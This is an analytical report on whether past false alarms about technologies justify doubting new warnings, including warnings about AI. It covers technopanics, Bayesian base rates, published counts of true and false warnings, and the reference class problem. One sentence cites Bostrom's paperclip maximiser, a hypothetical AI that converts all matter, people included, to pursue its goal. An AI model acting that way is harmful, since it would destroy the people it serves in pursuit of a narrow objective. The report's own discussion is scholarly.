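# False alarms about new technologies, and how to judge a long causal argument for harm

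## The argument from past false alarms

People often doubt a new warning about technology because past warnings were false alarms. People have predicted mass famine, exhausted mines, poisoned air and the end of civilisation, and most of those predictions failed. Sceptics conclude that the latest one will probably fail too. They often add that the predicted harm would happen only if a long series of events went one particular way. Both reasons can justify some doubt, but how much depends on counts and probabilities that sceptics rarely supply.

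In this report, a warning is a public claim that a technology or activity will cause serious harm, whether or not the claim proves true. A false alarm is a warning whose predicted harm did not occur and would not have occurred without preventive action. The last condition matters in cases like industrial pollution. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), a magazine essay, includes the 1970s fear of a poisoned, uninhabitable world among many failed prophecies. It also reports that most wealthy countries mandated air scrubbers, better landfills and similar measures during that decade. The predicted harm did not occur, perhaps partly because people believed the warning. A missed hazard is the opposite error, a real harm that nobody warned of or whose warnings nobody acted on in time. A technology panic is widespread public fear of a new technology. The term describes only the reaction,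 since people can panic about a real danger.

According to Palladium, popular fear that technology will end civilisation is about a century old. Victorian intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industry would collapse, but the public hardly noticed. After the First World War, the idea that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation spread to nearly everyone who wrote about public affairs. Later fears centred on fallout, overpopulation, resource depletion, nuclear winter and global warming.

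### Two separate reasons for doubt

The inductive part of the argument uses past cases to judge a new one. James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes this argument in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. He calls fear of artificial intelligence the latest in "a series of panics, all of which have proven to be wrong", and lists earlier examples. The *New Republic* announced an age of famine in 1964, but an age of obesity followed. Writers in the early 1970s thought 4 billion people unsustainable, and the world now holds 8 billion. A pundit in 2019 expected the next pandemic to kill tens of millions in a short time, whereas Lewis puts the toll of Covid-19 at 7 million over three years. The list also includes peak oil and the zombie apocalypse. Lewis exempts nuclear war, which he considers a real existential threat that governments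 reduced by dismantling warheads.

The economist Bryan Caplan gives the inductive part a more numerical form in *So Far*. He argues that disasters must be rare, or civilisation would not have got this far, and that any estimate should start from that rarity. He then looks at how long a technology has run without disaster and how long people have been predicting one. If everybody had thought industrialisation harmless until ten years ago, sudden worry about it would deserve more attention than complaints that began in 1750. The point about rarity works best for harms that leave plenty of survivors to record them. It works less well for a harm that would leave no survivors, because anyone able to check the record would find no such disaster in it.

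The structural part of the argument concerns the shape of the predicted story and doesn't depend on history. Shermer (2017), a science writer, objected in Scientific American that doomsday scenarios require "a long sequence of if-then contingencies", any one of which can fail and stop the rest. A series of events in which each makes the next more likely is called a causal chain. His main example was the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which an AI built to make paperclips converts all the matter within its reach, including people. If a chain has five steps, and each has an 80% chance once the one before it has happened, the harm follows only about 33% of the time, even though each step is likely. But if each step has a 98% chance, the harm follows about 90% of the time, so the number of steps alone doesn't show that the harm is unlikely. Shermer's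 point also assumes that there is only one route to the harm.

The argument from past false alarms is independent of the structural argument, which holds that a harm is improbable if it depends on many steps. Readers may take them for one argument because both appear in Shermer's work. He opens a separate magazine article on runaway AI with a list of earlier existential warnings, from nuclear war to nanotechnology. A warning that coffee harms the people who drink it needs hardly any steps, so the structural argument doesn't apply, but a poor record of earlier food scares would still count against it. Conversely, a harm that needs eight separate pieces of bad luck is improbable even if every past warning in the field proved right.

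Refuting one part therefore does not refute the other, and a sceptic who uses both has to watch for double counting. If earlier warnings failed because their causal chains were long, the poor record already reflects the length of the chains, and it would be a mistake to mark the new warning down again for its length.

### Thierer's technopanics

Adam Thierer, a policy researcher then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, gives the most developed version of the inductive part in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013). He defines a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to new media or technologies, especially to young people's use of them. He adapts the idea from "moral panic", a sociological term for moments when a society comes to see some group or behaviour as a threat to its values.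 He thinks the most crucial device in these episodes is threat inflation, meaning elites' efforts to create more concern than a disinterested analysis would support. Unlike the neutral term "technology panic", his term therefore implies that the concern is exaggerated.

His cases are mostly about the internet. In 1995 a study by Martin Rimm reported that 83.5% of online images were pornographic. *Time* put the subject on its cover, and Congress soon passed the Communications Decency Act. Other researchers discredited the study within weeks, but lawmakers had already quoted its figures. In 2011 an Illinois state intelligence centre reported a cyber intrusion at a water utility, and newspapers wrote about foreign hackers. Federal investigators found that a contractor travelling in Russia had logged in to check the system, and that a pump at the utility had failed for an unrelated mechanical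 reason.

The longest case is the fear, in 2005 and 2006, that predators would use MySpace and Facebook to abduct children. In the House of Representatives, 410 members voted for a bill that would have barred social networks from schools and libraries, but the Senate never passed it. Thierer counters the fear with a 2002 study for the Justice Department, in which strangers carrying children off accounted for only 115 of an estimated 150,200 abductions. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the study came out before those sites grew popular. Later work by the social media researcher danah boyd supports him better. She found that the myths about the risk to teenagers had little to do with the reality.

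Thierer explains the pattern with a "fear cycle". Advocacy groups, researchers who need grants, companies with safety products to sell, journalists and politicians all gain from alarm, and each amplifies the others. This is a persuasive account of how a false alarm can spread. But it doesn't show how often warnings turn out to be false, because Thierer picked his cases to illustrate panics rather than sampling warnings in general.

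He wanted to prove a claim about how the law should respond to technological risk, and he sets out four possible responses: prohibition, regulation in advance, resilience (education, labelling and tools for self-protection) and adaptation by trial and error. For information technology, he wants the presumption to favour resilience and adaptation. He does not rule out regulation or even prohibition where there is evidence of clear harm, and he accepts that banning private ownership of uranium may be right. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, later applied the term to artificial intelligence and called 2023 and 2024 banner years for such panics.

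Lewis tries to prove more than Thierer does. He declares that the people warning about AI are wrong and that the only question is why they do it. He also argues that the many norms for responsible AI are at best unnecessary. He thinks that making these norms law would stifle economies and hurt the less well-off most.

### False, weakly supported, or not worth acting on

Lewis's commentary conflates three conclusions that need different support: that the warning is false, that it is weak evidence of harm, and that no action is justified.

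A poor track record bears most directly on the second. If people often raise the alarm when nothing is wrong, one more alarm should change a listener's mind only a little, but that doesn't show that nothing is wrong this time. Thierer himself worries that repeated panics create a "boy who cried wolf" problem, in which the public stops taking advocates, government and the press seriously. That worry would make little sense if every warning were false. In the fable, the villagers were right to discount the boy's cries, and the wolf came anyway. Palladium similarly concedes that each prediction of doom has its own reasoning, which readers should judge apart from the broader trend.

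Whether to act on a warning depends on the cost of the precaution and the size of the possible loss, as well as on the probability of harm. A precaution that costs $1 and would prevent a $100 loss pays for itself, on average, if the probability of the loss is above 1%. Someone can therefore think a warning very probably false and still want the precaution. Supporters of the precautionary principle go further. According to H. Sterling Burnett, a critic, they hold that a mere possibility of harm calls for precaution even where scientific evidence is absent or uncertain. Burnett replies that the principle is vague and leads to arbitrary regulation. His objection is to the policy, so it would stand even if some of the warnings were true.

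A warning can also be true without justifying regulation. Thierer points out that hammers smash fingers and that people occasionally kill with them. A warning about hammers would therefore be true, but no government licenses them.

### The arithmetic

Three ideas from probability distinguish these conclusions, and one invented example illustrates all three. In the example, someone has followed 1,000 new technologies for long enough to know which did serious harm. Nobody took preventive action, so every warning about a harmless technology was a false alarm.

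| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did serious harm | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Did not | 294 | 686 | 980 |
| Total | 312 | 688 | 1,000 |

A base rate is the share of cases in a class that had a given outcome. It is used as the starting probability for a new case. Here, 20 of the 1,000 technologies did serious harm, so the base rate is 2%.

A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened. Eighteen of the 20 harmful technologies had drawn a warning, so the probability of a warning given harm is 90%. Only 18 of the 312 technologies with warnings did harm, so the probability of harm given a warning is about 6%. People constantly confuse the two. Both figures are correct, but an advocate who recalls that experts foresaw nearly every past disaster is thinking of the 90%, while a sceptic who recalls how few predicted disasters arrived is thinking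 of the 6%.

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move a probability. It is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In the table, 20 technologies are harmful and 980 are harmless, so the prior odds of harm are 1 to 49. Warnings were given about 90% of the harmful ones and 30% of the harmless ones (294 of 980), so the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives posterior odds of 3 to 49, which is a probability of about 6%, the same result as the earlier calculation.

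In this imaginary world, 94% of warnings are false alarms, yet a warning still triples the odds of harm. A particular warning can therefore still be evidence of harm even though most warnings were wrong. A list of failed predictions, however long, cannot rule this out, because it leaves out the 688 technologies that nobody warned about.

Thierer's fear cycle is in effect a claim about the 30%. If the press and advocacy groups raise the alarm about harmless technologies almost as readily as about harmful ones, that figure rises towards 90%, the likelihood ratio falls towards 1, and a warning is almost no evidence of harm. Caplan roughly estimates the same figure in *So Far* when he asks how long people have been predicting disaster.

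Evidence about the particular case then multiplies the odds again. Suppose that, among technologies that already have a warning against them, a laboratory test result is ten times more probable for a harmful technology than for a harmless one. That result raises the odds of harm from 3:49 to 30:49, or from about 6% to about 38%. The 6% already takes the warning into account, so somebody who starts from it cannot multiply by 3 for the warning again.

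### The order of work

Testing the argument on a real case starts with establishing what harm the warning predicted, how large, and by when. In a 1932 debate on disarmament, Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Bombers did wreck cities within 13 years, but European civilisation survived, so the forecast failed as he worded it. The 2019 prediction in Lewis's list was also only partly right, since a pandemic arrived almost at once but, on his figures, killed fewer people than the pundit expected. Lewis also groups the fear of lost jobs with the fear of extinction under AI, though two centuries of mistaken alarm about automation and jobs have little bearing on extinction.

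Whoever judges a warning has to fix its wording first, because loose wording would let them decide afterwards which predictions were hits. They can then count how earlier warnings of that kind turned out, as a few studies have tried to do. The raw count needs correcting, and much depends on the reference class, which is the set of past cases to which they compare the new one, and on how the count treats harms that people prevented. They can then turn the corrected count into a probability. They estimate the causal chain separately, with each step conditional on the steps before it. Last, they consider counter-scenarios, which are plausible stories in which people adopt the technology and the predicted harm does not follow. They should also reserve some probability, called the catch-all, for outcomes that nobody has described.

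## Counting past warnings

Researchers have counted how past warnings turned out at least four times, and the share they judged true ranges from none to more than half. Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004) examines 31 health warnings about technologies of the 1950s and 1960s. According to a review of the same title in the magazine *Resources*, he judged 18 of them valid and 13 not. Green's unpublished manuscript *The Global Warming Alarm* (2011) describes 26 environmental alarms that he examined with Scott Armstrong, another forecasting researcher. They rated none of the forecasts accurate.

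Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, checked 88 cases in which critics had accused governments of regulating needlessly, and agreed with the critics about only four. Rode and Fischbeck reviewed forecasts of climate catastrophe in *Apocalypse now?* (2021). According to their university's press release, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), there were 79 forecasts, and all 48 whose deadlines had passed by the end of 2020 had failed.

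| Count | Who chose the cases | What qualified | How the researchers judged outcomes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazur | Edward Lawless, in a book of 1977 | Public controversies over health risks of technology, 1948 to 1971 | Mazur's reading of the science about 30 years later | 18 true, 13 false |
| Green and Armstrong | The two researchers, from the literature and experts' suggestions | Forecasts of man-made environmental catastrophe with expert, political and media backing and calls for strong action | Their own coding of each forecast's accuracy | 0 of 26 accurate |
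| Hansen and Tickner | Critics of regulation, whose examples the two researchers compiled | Any case that somebody had called a regulatory false positive | Reviews by international bodies, then national ones, then journal articles | 28 real risks, 32 undecided, 4 false positives, 24 in other categories |
| Rode and Fischbeck | The two researchers, from internet searches | Predictions of climate-related apocalypse since 1970 | Whether the catastrophe had arrived by the stated date | 48 expired and wrong, 31 not yet due |

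Someone who wants a base rate can't simply pick one of these four results or average them, because the counts cover different kinds of warning and the researchers disagree about what makes a warning false.

### Choosing the cases

Mazur took his cases from Lawless, who had already gathered them as issues that caused public controversy, among them fluoridated water, the pesticide DDT, the sweetener cyclamate, nuclear weapons tests and the contraceptive pill. Resources reports that expert judgement on many of them has changed since 1977, which is why Mazur wanted old cases. Lawless could not have chosen cases to fit verdicts that scientists had not yet reached, so the delay also protects Mazur's count against one kind of bias.

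The collection still leaves out warnings that the public ignored, because a warning had to cause a controversy to be included. A reviewer for the journal Choice, quoted by Mazur's publisher, points out that nobody has made a comparable study of unheeded warnings that later proved true. Including those missed hazards would raise the share of true warnings, but including ignored warnings that came to nothing would lower it, and there may be far more of those.

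Green and Armstrong used structured analogies to forecast where the alarm over global warming would lead. In this method, researchers collect similar past situations, code how each one turned out, and apply a preset rule to turn the results into a forecast. They searched the literature and asked experts to name other cases of widespread alarm over serious harm that would be expensive to avert, which gave them 71 proposals. They kept the 26 in which experts, politicians and the media endorsed a forecast of human catastrophe from human effects on the physical environment, and in which there were calls for strong action.

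This procedure probably favoured false alarms. People who hear the word "alarm" are likely to think of scares before warnings that everyone now accepts. The researchers also kept only cases with known outcomes, according to their description of the method in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, a critique on the statistician Gelman's blog. They could therefore see how a case had ended while deciding whether it was similar enough to keep. Nothing indicates that they excluded true warnings on purpose, but the procedure did not prevent them from doing so unknowingly.

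Their class of warnings is also more extreme than Mazur's. A warning that a chemical causes some extra cancers can come true without most people noticing, but a forecast of human catastrophe comes true only if the harm is enormous. Even a fair count would therefore probably find fewer successes among catastrophe forecasts than among health warnings.

Hansen and Tickner started from complaints that governments regulate too much. The agency's earlier volume of case studies covered only hazards that governments had failed to act on. Its editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of the opposite mistake, but got no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner therefore searched the literature for terms such as "health scares", "over-regulation" and "false alarms", and interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. A few authors supplied most of the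 88 cases. Mazur's book was one of the main sources, so his count and theirs are not fully independent.

Hansen and Tickner examined a list of cases that had already been called false alarms and found that about a third were real risks. This result should worry anyone who argues from a list of failed predictions without checking the entries. It is a measure of how reliable critics' lists are, and isn't an estimate of how often warnings in general are true.

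The researchers go further and conclude that false positives are "few and far between as compared to false negatives". Their evidence can't support that comparison. The false negatives come from case studies in a series about ignored early warnings, so the editors selected them for being false negatives. Nobody drew the two groups from a common pool, so the ratio between them depends on how many of each the researchers looked for.

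The forecasts in Rode and Fischbeck's class could only ever be counted as failures because, as they point out, a correct apocalyptic forecast would leave nobody to count it. *List of Climate-Related Apocalyptic Predictions* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2019) describes a collection of statements by public figures, drawn from internet searches and other online sources. Their later analysis found that forecasts with no mention of uncertainty are more visible online, so a search of that kind probably picks up too many overconfident forecasts and too few careful ones. About 43% of the forecasts in the collection did not mention uncertainty about the date. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, and other people in less than half of theirs.

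The expired forecasts also tend to have short deadlines. Only 11 of the 79 forecasts date from before 2000, so even if all 11 had expired by the end of 2020, at least 37 of the 48 failures must have had deadlines of about two decades or less. Some forecasters contributed several failures, so the 48 are not independent tests. According to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts*, the future King Charles repeatedly warned of irretrievable ecosystem collapse and gave a new date when the old one passed.

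Fischbeck thinks climate science has many solid results and that the record does not discredit it. He says the weak point is often the leap from a climate event to its consequences for people. Sea levels can rise as predicted without an apocalyptic flood, because people adapt. The 48 failed predictions were therefore about the collapse of societies or ecosystems, and counting them against a temperature forecast treats two kinds of claim as one.

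### Deciding which warnings were false

Researchers also score the same warning differently. Green and Armstrong coded the warning about radon in homes as wrong, while Hansen and Tickner list it as a real risk. Mazur treats the 1959 scare over weedkiller on cranberries as a false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner call it undecided. They list mercury in fish as a real risk, whereas Green dismissed that warning as a "bad alarm" in The Gazette, a newspaper. He argued that forecasters had extrapolated from high doses to low ones, and that 74% of Japanese women of childbearing age exceed the supposed danger level with no evidence of harm.

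Hansen and Tickner cite Mazur alone as the source for six of their 88 alleged false positives. They confirm none of the six as false positives and class two, mercury in fish and the flavouring monosodium glutamate, as real risks. If both are among Mazur's 13 false alarms, as the citations suggest, accepting Hansen and Tickner's classification would change his count from 18 true and 13 false alarms to 20 true and 11 false.

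Green and Armstrong's coding has had the closest outside check. They scored a forecast 1 if it was accurate, 0 if there was little or no effect, and −1 if the effect was the opposite of the one forecast. Gelman liked their general approach and tried it on the two cases he knew something about. One was the fear that electrical wiring causes cancer, which they had scored −1. His impression was that scientists agree there is no effect, so the score should have been 0.

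The other case was radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. Green and Armstrong gave that warning −1 too, which would mean that breathing radon at home saves lives. Gelman, who had worked on a large radon project in the 1990s, considered this a minority view. As far as he knew, researchers still believed that radon caused several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. Green and Armstrong also coded the government's response as harmful. The Environmental Protection Agency mostly recommends that owners test their houses and fix those with radon above a set level, and Gelman guessed that most observers would think this policy saves lives at a reasonable cost.

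Only the radon correction could change the tally, from none of 26 to one. One commenter on the critique proposed that recoding, and another noticed that no case had received the top score. Gelman picked the two cases because he knew the subjects, not because they looked weak, and he disputed the codes of both, so there is little reason to trust the codes of the other 24.

Green's definition of "false" is part of the problem. In his newspaper article he wrote that all 26 alarms were false either completely or to such an extent that the remedies did much more harm than the supposed problem. Under that definition, a warning about a real hazard counts as a false alarm if the government handles the hazard badly enough. Green and Armstrong judged that governments had acted in 23 of the cases and done harm in 20, so the second half of the definition could apply to many of the alarms. Like Lewis's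 commentary, the definition conflates whether a warning is true with whether to act on it. *Forecasting global climate change* (2015), a later paper, repeats the result more bluntly, reporting 26 alarms in two hundred years, with the forecasts wrong every time.

Hansen and Tickner make it much harder for a case to count as a false positive. They define a regulatory false positive as a case in which a government acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. They take the phrase from a scale for climate science, on which high confidence starts at 67%. If the evidence makes it 60% likely that a product is harmless, the case stays undecided. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, mobile phones were among the 32 undecided cases. Most reviews had found that phones were probably safe for people who had used them for less than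 ten years, but there was too little evidence about longer use.

The first condition excludes 11 alarms that no government acted on, including the claims that coffee causes pancreatic cancer and that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism. Large studies found no link between the vaccine and autism, and ten of the original article's 12 authors withdrew their support for its findings. The vaccine claim is not counted among the four false alarms because health agencies went on recommending the vaccine. Most people would still call it a false alarm, and it did damage, since it led British parents to have fewer of their children vaccinated. Counting all 11 excluded alarms as false would raise the total from 4 to 15, which is still fewer than the number of real risks.

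A simple verdict would mislead in two smaller categories. Seven cases involve what Hansen and Tickner call too narrow a definition of risk, as when a critic clears a product of one danger but overlooks another. Six involve a trade-off between risks. For example, nitrites in cured meat can form cancer-causing compounds in the body, but they also prevent botulism, an often fatal food poisoning. American regulators decided against a ban in the 1970s and required producers to use less nitrite and add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the harmful reaction. Critics nevertheless listed nitrites among the great unfounded scares.

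A case counts as a real risk more easily. Critics had written that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests. In 1996 a federal research programme reported that most forest ecosystems were not known to have suffered, but that pollution had damaged some sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the eastern states. Hansen and Tickner classify acid rain as a real risk because of that damage. They are right, but their method would give the same score to a prediction that forests would die across the whole country as to a prediction of only the damage that occurred. Their method tends to count a warning that exaggerates a real harm as true, while Green's definition can count it as false.

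Two of the four confirmed false positives concern diseases rather than technologies. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a crop blight to return and destroy much of the harvest, but the damage was far smaller. In 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected 12 soldiers at an army base in New Jersey, one of whom died. President Ford ordered vaccine for the whole population, but the epidemic never came, and officials stopped the programme over a possible link to a rare nerve disease after about 40 million people were vaccinated.

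The other two cases do concern technologies. The United States required warning labels on saccharin in 1977 because the sweetener gave rats bladder cancer, though the mechanism appears irrelevant in humans. American regulators were also slow to allow food irradiation, although international and national committees have found irradiated food safe to eat.

Hansen and Tickner doubt that the swine flu decision was a mistake, given what scientists knew in 1976 and how many people a pandemic could have killed. The same applies to saccharin, because nobody could have known then that the rat result would not carry over to people. In a count like this one, a false alarm is a warning about a risk that turned out not to be real, even if the warning was reasonable at the time.

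### What set true warnings apart

Mazur mainly wanted to know whether a reader could have told the true warnings from the false ones at the start, so he compared them on features visible in the earliest news reports. The source mattered most. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen campaigners. Warnings were also true more often when they appeared in isolation than when the news was already full of other health threats.

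Resources quotes Mazur's finding that "hyped" warnings, where journalists or their sources made unusual efforts to get attention, were no more or less likely to be valid than others. Heavy coverage therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1, although people often treat hype as a sign that a fear is unfounded. The result for isolation is more favourable to Thierer, who describes a fear cycle in which alarm produces more alarm.

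Both of Mazur's hallmarks would have counted against Rachel Carson's warning about DDT, yet Hansen and Tickner include DDT among the real risks. Carson had some scientific training, but Mazur classes her as a journalist and citizen because she did not work as a researcher at a scientific institution. Her warning was not isolated either. Her book, *Silent Spring*, reached readers who remembered the false alarm over cranberries and the true one over thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects.

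One exception doesn't refute a statistical pattern, and Mazur warns that the odds are a poor guide to a specific case. But 31 cases are few for comparing several features, and he uses the pattern to explain the same cases he found it in. The evidence would be stronger if someone had tested the pattern on a fresh set of warnings.

### Fears that fade without an answer

Fears about children and the media are the most familiar examples of technology panics, and nobody has turned them into a comparable count. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) explains why they recur. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported on hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema, and compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million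 by 1940, so the worry had grown while family life was changing very fast. People have since compared phones and social media to drugs.

Orben divides the cycle into four stages. First, a new technology takes up more and more of children's time, and people link it to a social change that already worries them. Second, politicians take up the cause, which is easy to do and makes them look like champions of children, and leave scientists to find the answer. Third, the scientists start almost from nothing because they have no general theory to carry over from the last technology. They first ask whether the new one harms all children alike, and only later look at which children, which content and which circumstances. Fourth, a newer technology arrives before this slow work can guide policy, and the cycle begins again.

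Comic books went through the cycle in the 1950s. The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed them for children's maladjustment, and his work helped bring about restrictive legislation. Teenage aggression remained a problem, and later critics blamed it on video games and music lyrics. An American task force concluded that violent television programmes contributed to violent behaviour, although important earlier studies had found that television did not make children more aggressive.

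This account explains why the fears recur, but not how often they were wrong. Orben writes that in each case the public moved on to the next technology without being calmed by evidence, and people can drop a fear that researchers never refuted. Counting the false alarms would require establishing whether each technology harmed children, and the research she describes suggests that the answer often depends on the child and the content. Her examples also all caused panics, so they can't show how many other technologies arrived without one.

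Pessimists Archive's newsletter essay *Too Much Too Much* reads more into the cycle. It presents a series of discoveries in which people worry about novels, find out that novels are harmless, and then repeat the process with radio. Orben describes no such discoveries. An old fear might fade for a simpler reason. According to *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous*, personal experience with a technology makes people less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. Such familiarity could remove a well-founded fear as easily as a baseless one.

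Writers now routinely introduce the latest worry about a technology by listing earlier ones. *The representation of adolescent social media use*, an analysis of British newspaper articles, presents social media as the latest in a series of worries that began with "reading addiction" in the eighteenth century and continued with radio, television and games. This history is a reason to ask for good evidence about social media, but it can't replace that evidence, because nobody has checked which of the earlier warnings were right.

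### Rules for a fair count

No published dataset seems to track warnings about new technologies across health, the environment, the media and weapons. Anyone who builds one should settle the sampling frame, the list or rule that determines which cases can be counted, before looking at any outcomes. The frame could be every warning about a new technology on the front pages of three named newspapers, in every fifth year from 1900 to 1990. The researcher would then use all of these warnings or a random sample. Of the four existing counts, Mazur's comes closest to this, thanks to Lawless.

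A list of past warnings leaves out the technologies that nobody warned about, so it can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio. To calculate one, a researcher has to start with a list of technologies, such as all the new chemicals companies registered in a given year, and search for warnings about each. This takes much more work, which may be why nobody has done it on a large scale.

The researcher should also set the scoring rule in advance. After fixing the wording of each warning, the researcher scores separately whether the hazard was real, whether it was as large as predicted, and whether the response was worth its cost. Acid rain in American forests would get a yes on the first question and, if the warning predicted general forest death, a no on the second. A single verdict can't record both answers, whether it is "real" or Green's "false".

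Coding should be blind where possible, because a coder who knows that a warning came true may be more inclined to call its source respectable. One person can read the original warnings and record who made them, how much coverage they received and what else was in the news, without knowing how they turned out. Another can judge the outcomes from scientific reviews without knowing who gave the warning. At least two people should do each job and report how often they disagreed. Blinding won't work for thalidomide or DDT, which everybody recognises, so it would help to report the results with and without such famous cases.

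The coders also need an "undecided" option, and the published result should show how much depends on those answers. In Hansen and Tickner's list, 28 of 88 cases (32%) are real risks. If all 32 undecided cases also turned out to be real, the share would be 68%. Leaving the undecided cases out, or counting them on one side without saying so, would hide most of that range.

A forecaster who predicts the same collapse five times, with a new date each time, has made one claim that it will happen and five claims about when, so the researcher should not count five separate failures of the underlying idea. The researcher should also record any preventive action that followed each warning.

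Finally, the researcher should publish the full list, with every code and the reason for it. Green and Armstrong, to their credit, made their codes public, and Gelman could not have challenged the radon score otherwise.

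## Choosing comparable cases and correcting the count

Even with a carefully coded list of past warnings, we still have to decide which of them a new warning resembles. Suppose a toxicologist warns that a new pesticide will build up in farmland and ruin the world's harvests. This is both a health warning about technology and a forecast of environmental catastrophe. Mazur found 18 of 31 health warnings about technology to be true, which would suggest a starting probability of 58%. Green and Armstrong found none of 26 forecasts of environmental catastrophe to be accurate, which would suggest a probability near zero.

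Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) explains that the same event can have different probabilities depending on how we classify it. Many philosophers think the problem is fatal to frequentism, the view that a probability is how often something happens in a class of cases. Hájek argues that the rival views have their own versions of it, including the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief, so calling an estimate a personal hunch doesn't avoid the problem. More data may not help someone judging a single warning either. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single case.

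### When to narrow the class

Ryan Briggs probably uses the widest class of comparable cases. According to *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, an essay on an online forum, Briggs pointed out that many people have predicted the end or total upheaval of the world, often brought about by gods, and that as far as anyone knows they have all been wrong. His critics wanted a narrower class. Some thought scientists might be better than theologians at predicting such events, and others thought failed religious prophecies were no evidence about secular ones. Briggs answered that his main point had been that warnings about AI closely match messianic prophecy in their outline.

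Critics who narrow the class of comparable cases need a reason that doesn't depend on how those cases turned out. A feature is a good basis for narrowing if people could see it when the warning was made and there is independent reason to expect it to affect whether warnings come true.

The size of the predicted harm passes this test. More has to happen for a forecast of catastrophe to come true than for a warning of a few extra cancers, and a famine across a continent also gives governments and farmers strong reasons to intervene before the full harm occurs. So it makes sense to count warnings of enormous harm separately from warnings of modest harm.

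The type of mechanism also matters when choosing comparable cases. A poison acts on the body whether or not anyone has heard of it. Whether a forecast of famine or unemployment comes true depends on how millions of people respond to prices and shortages. Failed forecasts of resource depletion are therefore poor evidence against a warning about a toxin, even if the same newspapers carried both.

Mazur found that warnings from recognised research institutions did better than others, so it makes sense to consider who gives a warning. The forum post *marcel2's quick takes* proposes that a future dataset record, more specifically, whether several people working on the technology thought it dangerous. These people know the technology well and usually lose something by criticising it. But they may also overrate its power, so somebody would have to check whether their warnings have been more reliable.

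Last, comparable warnings should rest on evidence of similar quality. A warning based on a measured effect in exposed workers doesn't belong in the same group as one based on extending a trend line for fifty years. Whoever sorts the warnings has to judge the evidence by what scientists knew at the time, because the evidence for a true warning nearly always looks better afterwards.

People can abuse all four features. With 31 cases, three yes-or-no features produce eight groups of about four cases each, and changing the verdict on one case in a group of four moves the share of true warnings by 25 percentage points. Adding a few more features leaves the new warning alone in its class, with no base rate. An advocate can get the same result by insisting that nothing like this technology has existed before, while a sceptic can widen the class until it includes every prophecy of disaster that gave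 a date. The best protection is to choose the features before looking at outcomes and to report results for both the wide and the narrow class. If those results are far apart, the starting estimate should be a range.

### The coffee example

Some sceptics offer a single example instead of choosing a class of comparable cases. In 2024 a social media thread described how rulers and alcohol sellers had once attacked coffee as a danger to society, and gave this as a reason not to fear AI. Critics replied that a hand-picked case shows almost nothing, because everybody already knew that people had been wrong to worry about something at least once, and anyone who looks for such a case will find one.

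Simple arithmetic supports the critics. If 10% of warnings are false alarms in one world and 90% are in another, a warning drawn at random is nine times as likely to be a false alarm in the second world, so drawing a false alarm is good evidence of being in that world. But someone who searches through 50 warnings for a false alarm will find one more than 99% of the time even in the first world. Finding one is almost certain in both worlds, so the likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1.

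The critics also considered whether the coffee story might work as an appeal to humility. It does show that fears of this kind can be wrong, but only people who are absolutely certain that AI is dangerous would need the reminder, and few claim to be. People who worry about AI make similar appeals. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to point out that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of nuclear power less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. That story shows that an eminent scientist can wrongly call something impossible, but not that any particular thing is possible.

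On a more charitable reading, the coffee story is meant to remind people that panics usually come to nothing, as a rule of thumb. The critics answered that people have also worried too little about dangers such as tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. To use the rule, a sceptic would have to show that panics outnumber ignored dangers, and nobody has done so.

This reply is right about the single example but undervalues the rule of thumb a little. Someone of sixty has lived through dozens of alarms and has some idea how they ended, even without keeping a dataset. When that person mentions coffee, the example stands for all those remembered alarms, which are the actual evidence. In the same way, a doctor who has learned from many patients that most headaches are harmless may mention only one of them. Experience can also teach people about motives. Those who have often heard alarms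 from somebody with a remedy to sell have good reason to discount the next one from such a source, much as Thierer does with his fear cycle.

The rule is only as reliable as the remembered cases behind it. The doctor finds out within weeks which headaches were serious, and sees patients who came for all sorts of reasons. Remembered public alarms are a much worse sample. People remember an expert's humiliating mistake because it makes a good story, but they are less likely to remember a disaster that somebody quietly prevented, or harm that built up over forty years. These gaps all favour the sceptic, and correcting for them changes the count considerably.

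### Harm that people averted

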